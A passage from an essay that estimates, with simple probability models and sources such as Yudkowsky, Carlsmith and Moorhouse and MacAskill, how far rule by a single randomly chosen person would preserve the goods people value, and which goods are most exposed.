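So only about 35% of people would hold all ten, although each good is very popular. About 74% would hold at least nine.

Even if 90% of people value each of the ten goods, the share who value all ten depends on how those values are correlated. If the same 10% of people valued none of the goods, 90% would value all ten. If each good had a different 10% who didn't value it, nobody would value all ten. Real values probably include both patterns. A callous person may care little about several goods at once, which raises the share who value all ten. But Schwartz found that people who care most about novelty tend to care less about tradition, which lowers it.

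A person living under a randomly chosen ruler risks having one who does not value a good that the person does. If the goods are independent, the chance of this is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, for each good. The chance that it happens for at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%.

The calculation doesn't account for differences in rank and form, and it doesn't specify what happens to a good the ruler doesn't care about. The ruler might ban it, ignore it or help other people enjoy it.

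### Whether one missing value ruins the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that losing a single human value could be disastrous. He thinks a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human values in detail. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values that never gets bored, and so might repeat one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might care about the feeling of helping a friend or making a discovery, but not about whether either had really happened. A third might make real discoveries with no one conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

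Yudkowsky was writing about minds unlike ours, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An even deeper atheism* why the argument wouldn't also apply between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends think endlessly repeated bliss, or a life of pleasant illusions, would be fine. If they would still think so after careful reflection, the argument seems to imply that they would ruin the future too.

The argument relies on the idea that similar goals can lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues them with enormous power. Two rulers might both want people to enjoy music, but one judges success by how much people sing and the other by how much pleasure they feel. In an ordinary village, they would support much the same things, such as festivals and music lessons. With unlimited power, the first might make everyone sing all day while the second might replace music with direct brain stimulation,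 and neither would consider the other's world a success.

Carlsmith quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who objects that computer programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose, even though a face without one hardly looks human. Similarly, Yudkowsky's examples each remove an entire value, and real mistakes may not be like that. The objection seems even stronger for human rulers, since almost any of them would know what boredom is. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

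Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more pessimistic in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a future in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, without war or unnecessary suffering. They argue that even this future could lose most of its possible value through one mistake, for example about how to treat conscious computer programs. They illustrate the point by treating the value of a future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1:

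value = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄ × *x*₅

If four factors are perfect and the fifth is 0.1, the value of the future is only 0.1, although the factors average 0.82. If all five are random, they average 0.5, but the value averages only about 0.03.

The result depends on multiplying the factors. If the goods added up instead, the future with one poor factor would keep 82% of its value. Different goods probably combine in different ways. Most people would think a world without music much poorer but still well worth living in, so music's value seems to add to that of other goods. Consciousness is more like a multiplier, because without it nobody could enjoy anything else. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises a different objection, that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing. A cruel ruler could create one, so the model may understate the danger of rule by one person.

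"Most of its value" also has an unusual meaning here. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare each future with roughly the best that humanity could achieve. A future has less than half of that value if getting it for certain would be worse than a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction. As *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, everyone living in a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be delighted with it.

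How much a person would lose depends partly on how much they want. Someone who hopes for a happy society on Earth could be satisfied by many different rulers. Someone who thinks that twice as many flourishing galaxies would be twice as good needs nearly all of the universe's resources to go to the best possible use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most plausible moral theories are demanding in roughly this way, but acknowledge that few people today have values on such a scale. For most people, losing something they love here and now is probably a more serious concern than losing distant galaxies.

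### Reflection and bargaining

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictatorship could turn out well, because the dictator might come to appreciate other people's values after reflecting on them with the help of a very capable AI.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead people to the same values. People now agree on the importance of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people may disagree much more about what to use them for. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. People who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction has taken them far apart. Many people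 may also not want to follow the conclusions a wiser version of themselves would reach. Carlsmith doesn't rule out that people would converge, but he calls it a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have more hope for bargaining between people who want different things. For example, someone who cares a lot about litter could agree to recycle if a neighbour who cares a lot about recycling stops dropping litter. On a much larger scale, people who want an ordinary happy society could have our galaxy while those who want to create as much happiness as possible use the others. Both groups would get nearly everything they want.

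Bargaining works best when people want different things, and it can fail when they want almost the same thing. Two people who both value worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because no single act of worship honours both gods. Bargaining also requires each side to have something the other needs. A ruler who controls everything has no need to bargain, so rule by one person removes the remedy that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider most promising.

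### Tolerance

A tolerant ruler could preserve what other people value without valuing it too. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that human ethics already includes ways of living with people whose values differ, such as respecting their boundaries and leaving them free to pursue their own aims. Someone who likes paperclips but obeys the law and cooperates is no great problem for their neighbours.

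Tolerance could make a large difference even if the ruler had no more in common with his subjects. In the example of ten independent goods, suppose he allows nine out of ten of the goods that he doesn't care about. The chance that a person loses at least one good then falls from 61% to about 9%.

But tolerance is itself a value, and people differ in how highly they rank it and what they apply it to. They also tend to be least tolerant of acts they consider seriously wrong, so tolerance may fail where disagreement is deepest. The Puritans who burned the *Book of Sports*, for example, considered Sunday archery a serious wrong rather than a harmless difference in taste.

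Some goods also need more than permission. A person who wants to live in a community that keeps the Sabbath can't do so if everyone else works that day. Practices can also disappear without anyone banning them, as lullabies and dancing apparently did among the Northern Aché. A small people might lose its songs even under a ruler who allowed them, if the young had to move away to find work.

Even a tolerant ruler might change his mind or have a less tolerant successor. Carlsmith observes that people have never had to rely on sharing the same values, because laws and other checks on power stop any one person from deciding everything. Subjects of a single ruler could rely only on the ruler's goodwill.

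### The goods most exposed

Sexual and personal freedom seems especially at risk under a single ruler, because countries differ on it more than on any other subject in the World Values Survey. People with ordinary values are at risk too. Two men who want to marry may want what most rulers would want for themselves, a life with someone they love, but they could lose it because the ruler objects to same-sex couples.

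A secular ruler might see no reason to leave room for religious devotion, while a devout one might promote a single faith and suppress the rest. A member of a small religion might be safer under an indifferent ruler than under a devout follower of another faith. Purity, on which nations also differ widely, is vulnerable for similar reasons.

Tradition ranks low almost everywhere, so a randomly chosen ruler would probably not make it a priority and might neglect inherited customs. Power ranks low too, but anyone who seizes control of the world presumably values power more than most people do.

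The welfare of foreigners and animals would depend on how far the ruler's moral circle extended. Time with friends and family seems safer. In both Brazil and Britain, at least half of the participants asked about pleasure mentioned it, and no other example was as common in both countries. It also takes little to provide, and few rulers would have a reason to forbid it.
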